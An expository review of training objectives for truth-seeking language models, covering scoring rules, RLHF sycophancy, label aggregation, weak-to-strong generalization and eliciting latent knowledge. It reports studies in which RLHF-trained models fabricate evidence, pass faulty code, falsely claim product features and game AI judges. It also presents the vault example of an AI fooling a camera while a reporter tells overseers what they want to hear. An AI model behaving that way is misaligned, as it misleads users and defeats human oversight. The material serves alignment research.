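# Training objectives for truth-seeking models when no human label reflects ground truth

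## Truth, approval and imitation as training targets

Developers train language models mostly on examples and feedback from people, who are sometimes wrong. A model trained to imitate people's answers learns their mistakes too, and a model trained to win their approval learns to give the answers they approve of, whether or not those are correct. Truth-seeking training objectives are meant to reward a model for being right instead, on questions for which nobody has reliable answers.

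A training objective is a formula that turns a model's outputs into a number. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters to raise that number if it is a reward or score, or lower it if it is a loss. The formula usually compares the output with a label, which is an answer or rating that someone, usually a person, has attached to a training example. Ground truth is whether a claim is true, regardless of what anyone says or believes about it. For example, when a radiologist notes that a scan shows a tumour, the note is the label, and whether the patient has a tumour is the ground truth. Engineers often use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless for many purposes. A source is anyone or anything whose answers serve as data, whether a person, a document or another model.

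### How a language model learns

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first stage of training, developers train it on a vast body of text to minimize the loss −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The next token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the text. The resulting base model continues true and false documents equally well.

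The second stage uses human ratings, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's answers or pick the better of two. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three easily confused quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. RLHF raises the reward model's score, which reflects correctness only as far as the raters noticed it.

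When a program can check an answer, as with unit tests or formal proofs, developers can use the check as the reward, but choosing a reward is harder for all other answers.

### Proper scoring rules and calibration

If a model is to report probabilities, the grading has to make honest probabilities pay. A scoring rule takes a forecast and the event that then happens and returns a number, higher being better. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and announces p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if announcing p = q gives the forecaster the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other announcement does worse. The two best-known strictly proper rules, for a yes-or-no question, are:

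- the logarithmic score: log p if the answer is yes, log(1 − p) if it is no;
- the Brier score: −(1 − p)² if the answer is yes, −p² if it is no. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the figure and changes nothing else.)

Forecasters get the best expected logarithmic or Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected logarithmic score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p = q. For the Brier score, negated so that higher is better, the slope is 2(q − p), which is also zero only when p = q. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a logarithmic score of −0.61 from reporting 0.7 and −1.39 from reporting 0.99.

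Some plausible scoring rules fail to reward forecasters for reporting exactly what they believe. If a forecaster who reports probability p of "yes" scores p when the answer is yes and 1 − p when it is no, then one who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 1. Accuracy, which depends only on which answer the forecaster considers likelier, is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 0.51 and 0.99 receive the same score and the forecaster has no reason to distinguish them.

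Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims given 80% turn out true 80% of the time. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every day is calibrated, but those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the goal of forecasting as sharpness, meaning concentrated forecasts, subject to calibration. A strictly proper score rewards both sharpness and calibration.

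A proper scoring rule does not guarantee truth, because it rewards forecasters for reporting their actual probability of whatever event the scorer records. A forecaster scored against the weather does best by reporting their beliefs about the weather, but if the scorer records what a person wrote down, the forecaster does best by predicting what people write down.

### What each objective is best satisfied by

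If a fraction q of the people who label a question answer yes, and a model trained to imitate them gives yes a probability p, its average log loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is the negative of the expected logarithmic score, and it is smallest at p = q. With enough data and capacity, the best imitator therefore reproduces the distribution of labels. It is perfectly calibrated about labels, and departing from them greatly increases its loss. On a question where 80% of labels are false, the imitator's average loss is 0.50, while a model that put 99% on the truth would have a loss of 3.69. A base model also imitates, but it conditions on context, so it reproduces the distribution of writers of similar documents and will produce better physics when continuing a physics textbook than a forum thread.

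Approval has a different optimum. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual RLHF objective, which is expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets how hard training pushes. The best distribution over answers y to a prompt x is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where r is the reward and π_base the starting model. Each answer keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The reward, in turn, comes from comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice, the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds with which raters prefer one to the other. Put these together and the final odds between two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' preference odds raised to the power β.

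Suppose the starting model gives a false but agreeable answer 30% of the time, and raters prefer it to the true answer 60% of the time. Approval training raises the false answer's share to 39% at β = 1, 76% at β = 5 and 96% at β = 10. A model that imitated the raters' choices would give the false answer 60% of the time. Approval training therefore magnifies raters' preferences, whichever answer they favor. If 60% had preferred the true answer, training at β = 10 would have nearly eliminated the false one. In both cases the model learns to give the answer raters prefer, and the truth affects training only through their preferences.

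Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor responses that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user voices a mistaken belief, generated 64 responses that endorse the belief and 64 that correct it, and scored them all. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then drew several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Drawing more answers made agreement with the false belief more common on the prompts where endorsing responses had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

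### Evidence that approval and accuracy come apart

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known controlled study. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 9.4 and 6.0 percentage points in the two question-answering set-ups and by 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong outputs that judges accepted also rose, from 46.7% to 70.2% and from 41.0% to 65.1% in question answering, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. After training, the story model's invented evidence was more convincing, and the programming model's faulty programs often passed the few tests that judges wrote.

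These numbers deserve much less weight than they appear to. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that it cut the stories so short that some 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories. When they re-ran one of the question-answering set-ups with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original result still supports the claim that training on approval makes a model more persuasive when neither the model nor its evaluator can find out the answer, which is narrower than the claim in its title. That situation is not typical of a well-run RLHF pipeline, but it does resemble training when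 no label reflects ground truth.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later compared an assistant before and after RLHF in a simulated shop. By design, the customer who rates the assistant sees only the price, while the assistant may know the product's features. Training for customer satisfaction raised the share of responses with the top rating by 48%, to more than 80%. When the assistant had no information about the feature that the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, it did so in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. The probabilities that the model gave in a separate multiple-choice test had not worsened to the same extent. The model had mostly stopped reporting what it could still work out, so it may be possible to recover that information.

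Raters who never learn how things turned out cannot easily fix this problem themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the right assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the wrong one 21%. When they didn't see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's track record made no reliable difference. The experiment measured reliance and involved no training, but participants who never saw the answers were in much the same position as a rater with no answer key.

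Replacing the human rater with an AI judge doesn't help much either, because the derivation above doesn't assume the rater is human. In one comparison in *SeekJudge* (2026), agents that operate computers were trained on an AI judge's verdicts. Their pass rate rose 30.1 points according to the judge but 5.1 points according to a rule-based check of the same attempts. With a better judge, the gap was smaller, with gains of 13.7 points according to the judge and 9.5 according to the check.

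### Five sources and three bars

In a small hypothetical case for comparing objectives, five sources answer two kinds of yes-or-no questions. On questions with scattered error, each source is right with probability 0.7, and the sources' mistakes are independent. On questions with shared error, each source is right with probability only 0.2 because most people have picked up the same misconception, such as that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Nothing indicates which kind a question is.

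| Chance of the true answer | Scattered error | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| A single source | 70% | 20% |
| A model that imitates the sources | 70% | 20% |
| Majority vote of the five | 83.7% | 5.8% |

The imitator draws its answers from the distribution of labels, so it is exactly as accurate as a typical source. The majority figures are the chance that at least three of five sources are right. Voting cancels scattered mistakes but reinforces shared ones. When half the questions produce scattered mistakes and half produce shared ones, voting doesn't improve accuracy, since the vote is right 44.7% of the time and a single source is right 45% of the time.

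An objective can therefore meet any of three standards. The lowest is to beat the average source. A model trained on human answers can sometimes do this by giving its most likely answer instead of sampling one at random. The second is to beat the pooled sources, here the majority vote. The highest is to correct a shared error, which means giving the true answer where most sources give the same false one. This requires the model to identify when the majority is wrong, because a model that always contradicted the majority would be right on 94.2% of the shared-error questions but only 16.3% of the others.

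The case assumes that each question has a true answer that does not depend on the sources. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction*, dispute that datasets contain such answers, since people choose what to measure, whom to ask and which categories to use. They cite a well-known mushroom dataset whose compilers labelled species of unknown edibility "poisonous", so the data no longer distinguish them from species known to be poisonous. The objection is strongest for questions whose categories are themselves a choice, such as whether a remark is positive in tone or a crater on Mars counts as "fresh". Two careful answer keys to such a question can differ without either being mistaken, and "more accurate than the sources" may have no definite meaning. The objection is much weaker once the question is fixed. Whether a mushroom poisons the person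 who eats it does not depend on its label, so the mushroom example shows that labels can differ from the truth.

### Why labels alone cannot expose a shared error

Suppose four of the five sources answer yes to a question and the fifth answers no. One explanation is that the true answer is yes and each source is right with probability 0.8. Another is that the true answer is no and each source is right with probability 0.2. Under either explanation, the probability of those particular answers is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8.2%. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1, so the answers leave the odds between the explanations unchanged. Adding more sources would not help, because both explanations give any set of answers the same probability.

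In the running case, a learner cannot tell from the vote splits alone when the majority is wrong. With many sources, scattered-error questions split about 70–30 and shared-error questions about 80–20, so a learner could side with the majority on the former and against it on the latter. But it would need to know already that an 80–20 split indicates a misconception, because the same splits would appear if the 80–20 questions were simply easier.

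Remedies that look purely technical tend to require some of the missing ground truth. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops RLHF from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It is a penalty on agreement, applied only to prompts where the user's belief is false, so somebody must first identify which beliefs are false. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trains on an evaluator's verdicts about the model's reasoning, and late in training its accuracy collapses while the reward keeps climbing. Supplying true answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

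Training needs something besides the labels to distinguish truth from approval and imitation. This can be an observation, such as an outcome that arrives later, a proof that a machine can check, or evidence inside the model of what it has already inferred. Without such an observation, training has to rely on an assumption about how sources produce their claims or how true claims fit together, and the result can be no more reliable than that assumption.

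## How far a model trained on human answers can surpass the people who gave them

If sources make their mistakes independently, a model trained only on their answers can become more accurate than any of them. It doesn't need labels showing which answers are right, because the mistakes are scattered and the correct answer is therefore the most common one. The gain appears when the model gives the most likely answer rather than reproducing the full range of human answers.

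### Low temperature as a vote

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) say that a model transcends the experts it learned from when it earns a higher average reward than the best of them. They first prove that plain imitation cannot achieve this when every expert answers the same mix of questions. The ideal imitator reproduces the average of the experts' answer distributions, so its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

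Lowering the sampling temperature can make a model more accurate than the labels it learned from. At temperature τ, a model gives each answer with a probability proportional to p^(1/τ), where p is the probability it learned. At τ = 1 the learned probabilities are unchanged, and as τ falls towards zero the probability of the most likely answer approaches 100%. When 70% of labels are right, as on the scattered-error questions of the running case, an ideal imitator's chance of giving the true answer rises from 70% at τ = 1 to 84% at τ = 0.5 and 97% at τ = 0.25. The most likely answer is the one that most labels gave, so low temperature works like a majority vote and makes the model less accurate when most labels are wrong. If only 20% of labels are right, the chance of a true answer falls to 6% at τ = 0.5 and 0.4% at τ = 0.25.

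Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a model can surpass the people it learns from. They trained small language models on Lichess games by players below a maximum rating. The training data included the moves and results but no ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. Low temperature helped a great deal in a few positions and little in most. Weak players often play reasonably until one bad blunder, but they make different blunders, so low-temperature sampling removes them by acting as a majority vote over the players' moves.

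A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Consistent with this, the moves in the 1500 data varied less in positions that occurred often. They describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

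A vote can succeed even when most answers are wrong, if the wrong answers differ. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model's most likely answers were right more than 80% of the time. Voting fails on the shared-error questions of the running case because they are yes-or-no questions, so everyone who is wrong gives the same answer.

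### Weighing sources by their estimated reliability

A majority vote counts a careful source and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rate without knowing any true answers. They designed the method for patient records, and it later became a standard way to combine labels from paid online workers.

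In its simplest form, source i answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability pᵢ, independently of the other sources once the true answer is fixed. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

log odds of yes = Σ wᵢ over sources answering yes − Σ wᵢ over sources answering no, with wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)).

In this weighted vote, a source that guesses at random has weight zero, and one that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so its "no" counts as evidence for yes. If one source is right 90% of the time and four others are right 60% of the time, the good source has a weight of 2.20 and the others 0.41 each, so it outvotes the other four combined. The weighted vote is then right 90% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a majority vote. The full version gives each source a table of probabilities for every combination of true and reported answer, which also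 captures habits such as missing rare diseases.

The accuracies pᵢ are unknown, and estimating them seems to require the true answers. The method gets round this by alternating between two steps:

1. Starting from provisional answers, such as the majority's, estimate each source's accuracy as the share of its answers that match them.
2. Use those accuracies in the formula to compute new probabilities for the answers, then return to the first step until the figures settle.

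This procedure, called expectation–maximization, estimates the accuracies that make the observed answers most probable. It can beat the majority vote, and so pass the second bar, because it gives more weight to sources that often agree with other reliable sources. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) gives an example of a crowd consisting mostly of random guessers. As the crowd grows, the weighted vote converges quickly on the true answers, but the majority vote does not.

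Estimating reliability still doesn't settle whether the sources are mostly right or mostly wrong, because their answers are equally probable either way. Gao and Zhou resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the sources are right more than half the time on average, though individual sources may do worse than chance.

The independence assumption is harder to defend, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls it debatable. If four people take their answers from the same mistaken website, they agree with one another unusually often. The procedure then rates them as accurate and gives little weight to a fifth person who knows better. Gao and Zhou also found that majority voting is more reliable than the weighted vote when the model of the sources is wrong. In the running case, all five sources are equally accurate, so they receive equal weights and the result is the same as a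 majority vote.

### Learning from whoever knows the subject

Text on the internet differs from the running case because people choose what to write about. If cryptographers write most of the text about cryptography, a model that imitates that text imitates cryptographers on cryptography and lawyers on law. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection, as distinct from the cancelling of errors, which they call skill denoising. For two experts a and b, they show that a model can beat both of them in this way only if

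E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_a(x) is expert a's expected reward on question x and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. On average, the better expert on a question must also be the likelier one to have written about it.

Selection in who writes about a subject can correct some mistakes that most people share. Suppose that 90% of people hold a misconception, but the 10% who know better each write about the subject twenty times as often. They supply 69% of the relevant text, so the model's most likely answer is correct, even though a poll of the same population would give the wrong one. Selection doesn't help when the misconception also dominates what people write, and it may make things worse on subjects that mainly attract enthusiasts for a false theory.

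In the experiment on selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their fictional facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the total. The trained model's accuracy was almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew. It fell as experts wrote more about areas they didn't know.

A model can also combine facts known to different people. If one person knows which town a scientist was born in and another knows which country the town is in, neither can name the scientist's country of birth, but a model trained on both people's answers might. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on simulated experts, each with knowledge of one area, and asked it questions that required combining facts from two areas. It answered 34% correctly, against 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right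 type. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose above 60%.

This third form, skill generalization, is not obviously limited to what any source believes, since the model can reach conclusions that appear nowhere in the data. Those conclusions still depend on the facts behind them, and the simulated experts in this experiment never stated a false fact. A model that combines a shared misconception with other facts will reach new false conclusions just as readily.

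### Whether training itself favors correct answers

Each of these effects depends on who made the errors and how widely those errors varied. Training may even favor truth when correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, perhaps because correct solutions follow one set of rules, which makes them easier to compress. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule.

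Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the correct solution with one incorrect solution and checking which the model finds likelier. That comparison is biased. Suppose a problem has twelve possible wrong answers and a model gives the correct answer 50%, matching its frequency in training, and spreads the other 50% evenly over the twelve. Each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the correct one wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for correct solutions as a group. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

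share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(falseᵢ)).

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data has a share of exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions exist.

| Largest of the four main models (86 million parameters) | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors: how often the correct solution wins a pairwise comparison | 87.4% |
| Random errors: share against the one error in the training data | 77.6% |
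| Random errors: share against all possible errors | 59.0% |
| Single false rule: share | 48.8% |

The excess over 50% is 9 points when measured against all possible errors, and about 28 and 37 points on the two narrower measures. The smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million parameters, had shares below 50% even against random errors, partly because they assigned probability to wrong solutions that had never appeared. In a second dataset, where each problem appeared with either correct or incorrect solutions, models with 12 million parameters or more showed the preference, which reached 59.4% at 86 million.

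Training did not filter out the consistent false rule at any size. The models favored the correct solution in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, falling below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models favored the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they favored it in 90%. The bias described above does not affect these figures, because the rule allows only one wrong solution to each problem.

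A separate experiment doesn't fit the pattern and shows that consistency alone does not decide whether an error survives training. In it, a single false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution had a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

How predictable an error is seems to matter more than how complex its rule is. Krestnikov trained models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on errors drawn from a fixed list. The correct solution's share was 54% to 57% when the errors were drawn at random, but 43% to 45% when one digit of the problem determined the error and the models could learn which to expect. Even then, the correct solution remained likelier than that error, and the drop may partly reflect the models' lower confidence in the arithmetic. An earlier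 version of the study claimed that errors are filtered more strongly the longer their rule takes to describe, but Krestnikov withdrew the claim when the effect vanished under the corrected measure.

The models are small and the problems artificial, but the experiments come close to isolating the effect of the training objective. The objective gave correct solutions a modest advantage over errors that the models could not predict, and usually none over errors that followed a rule. A popular misconception is more like an error that follows a rule than like random noise.

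### Why a text predictor may keep track of truth

A model may benefit from telling true statements apart from false ones even if it doesn't favor the true ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a document that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the earth is flat. A model that can identify the first claim as false can better predict the second.

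The check for such clustering used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event mentioned was certain to have happened. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If these were spread at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but both were false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often. This is only indirect support, because an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

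A simple model of text shows how much a predictor could gain. Each example contains two facts, such as a country with its capital and a politician with a nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are filled in at random. When there are very many possible answers, knowing which kind of example it is reduces the average loss on the second fact by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

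The saving is largest, at one bit, when half the examples are true, and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even a small saving can be enough for a network to learn to separate true examples from false ones. Small transformers, the type of network used in language models, first memorized the facts and later developed internal states in which a straight boundary separated the two groups. In the simplest version, the network compares its stored answer with the one in the text. When they match, parts of the internal signal cancel, and the network gives a higher probability to its stored answer to the next question.

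This is one reason to expect language models to contain information about truth that their outputs don't directly show. Consistency probes try to read that information. But the network tracks agreement with the most frequent answer in its training data, which is how Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their simulation. If most of the training text repeats the same mistake, the mechanism would mark the mistake as true and the correction as false. It would also help the model continue a false document with more falsehoods, since that is what such documents contain.

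### Weak-to-strong training

A model that already holds relevant knowledge may need labels only to learn what task it should perform. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for a human supervisor. They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on true labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

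PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

A student model scores 0 if it copies its supervisor perfectly and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. In one test on photographs, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student was 64.2% accurate, and a student trained on true labels was 74.9% accurate, so the student recovered 42% of the gap. The student's image features came from training without any labels, so this is a fairly clean case of labels drawing out something the model had already learned.

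With models from the GPT-4 family, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap on 22 language-classification datasets. The smallest supervisors produced almost no gain on chess puzzles. Students trained as reward models, to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. RLHF depends on this task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models much more capable than their raters.

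Much of the shortfall comes from the student copying its supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that minimizes its loss on the weak labels would reproduce the supervisor exactly, so it can do better only if it fits those labels imperfectly. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at peak accuracy would have helped, but identifying the peak requires true labels.

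The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. For the largest student with the smallest supervisor, this raised the median share recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few cases, the student agreed with the truth more often than with its training labels. The term helped less, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and it can only reinforce correct beliefs that the student already has.

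### When a student copies systematic errors

How much a student model improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes as well as how many. Burns and colleagues showed this using two equally accurate sets of labels. In one set, the errors came from a simpler classifier that used some of the student's own internal features. The student could reproduce these errors exactly, and it barely improved on its supervisor. For the other set, the researchers flipped labels at random, and the student became far more accurate than the labels.

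Later theory quantifies how much a student can improve on its supervisor under squared error. It assumes that the student can represent the true function, as well as any average of two functions it can represent. Training moves the student to the representable function closest to the supervisor's labels, which guarantees that it improves on the supervisor by at least its remaining distance from those labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) calls this distance the misfit and finds that the gain is roughly equal to it. Researchers can measure misfit without true labels, so it would be a convenient sign of progress. However, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) points out that such results often simply assume that the student can represent the truth.

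Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop that assumption for students that learn linearly. They divide the supervisor's error into a part the student can represent, which it inherits, and a part it cannot, which it filters out. The gain equals the filtered error minus the error the student would have made even with true labels. In two examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The second student does worse than its supervisors because it inherits their largest error in full.

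Unlabeled data is not enough to determine whether a student will do better or worse than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical, but the true function differs. Training on the first supervisor improves on that supervisor in one world and does worse than it in the other, so any rule that uses only the observable data must fail in at least one of them. Having several supervisors doesn't solve the problem, because their disagreements show how their errors differ but not what error they share. A limited number of true labels does solve it, and the number needed depends mainly on how many directions the supervisors' disagreements leave unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

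The gain can also disappear when the supervisor's training data differ from the examples it labels for the student. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider a supervisor that learns to recognize cows and camels from photographs in which cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. If unusual backgrounds are equally common in the supervisor's training data and in the photographs it labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student can fail to do so even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident produced substantial gains across ten pairs of models. This works only if the student's confidence is a better guide than the supervisor's labels, which may not be true when the student absorbed a misconception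 in pretraining.

Human supervisors may be harder to surpass than small models. Burns and colleagues warn that their student models may never have learned the features needed to imitate a weaker model, whereas future models will probably represent human behavior in detail. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can learn which mistakes people make and when, and training on human labels would then reward it for reproducing those mistakes.

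## Getting a model to report what it knows instead of what a person would say

A model can work out the right answer and still learn from human labels to give the wrong one. The Alignment Research Center calls the task of getting the right answer out of such a model "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Knowledge is latent when it affects a model's predictions but doesn't show in its answers. If developers could reward a model for reporting that knowledge, the model could correct its sources' mistakes without better labels.

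### The vault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system guards a diamond by operating the vault's mechanisms while a camera films the room. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions predicted to produce such a video.

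Some actions make the video look good without keeping the diamond safe, such as replacing it with a fake or feeding the camera a false picture. If the actions are too complicated to follow, people see only a diamond on its pedestal and approve. But the predictor had to take the fake into account to predict that the camera would still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they treat this as a clear case of it because some feature of the predictor's computation tracks the swap and makes the predictions more accurate.

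Developers could try to extract this knowledge by adding a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on simple situations in which people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't.

Two very different reporters would do well in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while one of the person's variables is the diamond's location.

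- The **direct translator** works out the person's variables from the predictor's. It finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and gives its location in human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

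### Why label accuracy favors the wrong reporter

Suppose people label 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrongly, and a reporter earns a point for each label it matches. A perfect human simulator scores 1,000 because it reproduces the 20 mistakes, while a perfect direct translator scores 980, so choosing the reporter with the higher score wrongly selects the simulator. Burns and colleagues saw something similar when their student models learned their supervisors' mistakes and became less accurate late in training.

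More labels of the same quality make the problem worse. If both reporters put 99% on their answers, each wrong label adds log₂(0.99/0.01), or 6.6 bits, more to the direct translator's loss than to the human simulator's. Over the 20 wrong labels, the difference is 133 bits. If developers added a penalty of one bit for every bit it takes to describe a reporter, the direct translator would have a lower total loss only if its description were at least 133 bits shorter. With a million labels and the same error rate, it would have to be about 133,000 bits shorter.

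Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the harm from labeling errors. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person finds it clearly worse than an alternative, so that the reporter doesn't have to copy arbitrary habits in human answers. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a label might be mistaken, or recheck the few labels that most influence what the reporter learns. Christiano and colleagues consider these errors more manageable than the problem that remains with perfect labels, when both reporters score 1,000 and the data give no reason to prefer the direct translator.

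### Better labels and stronger overseers

Christiano and colleagues test remedies in a game where a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. One plausible failure, even an unlikely one, rules out a method, because they want methods that work however capable the model becomes.

One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Someone who has disabled a camera knows it is off, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. However, a reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would get every label right and still miss a trick based on physics that nobody understands.

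AI assistants could improve people's understanding. In debate, for example, models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and other methods break a hard question into parts that people can check. This could still fail if training a predictor takes much less effort than investigating and explaining. With any realistic amount of resources, people and their assistants would then know less than the predictor, and the reporter could simulate the best-assisted person. People might instead adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but that model may have no variable that corresponds to a diamond, so they couldn't use it to answer their question about the diamond.

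### Penalizing how the human simulator works

Other remedies leave the labels alone and penalize features that the human simulator should have and the direct translator should lack.

A penalty on complexity should favor the direct translator over the human simulator when the predictor's concepts are close to ours. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only has to locate some human concepts in the predictor. But the direct translator grows as the predictor's concepts move further from ours, and the human simulator's size depends only on the human. If the predictor reasons about atoms or fields, the rule for counting the people in a room could be longer than a model of how people interpret video.

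**Computation time.** Simulating a person's reasoning takes computation, whereas the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The direct translator loses this advantage if the predictor has so many variables that answering even a simple question requires reading a great many of them, while the human reasoning needed in training is fairly easy to simulate. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than the one about complexity, and they leave open whether someone could design training questions that would make simulation too slow.

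The human simulator needs the finished video, but the direct translator can stop once the predictor has worked out what happened to the diamond. Penalizing the reporter for using late results should therefore favor the direct translator. This can fail if a thief first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft is still undecided. A reporter penalized for using late results could then report what people will believe.

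**Reliance on a model of the human.** The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. Some would penalize a reporter if another model could use the reporter's internal state to predict what people will believe. A human simulator could escape this penalty if its workings were scrambled so that it gave the same answers but was useless for any other purpose. If simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a translator.

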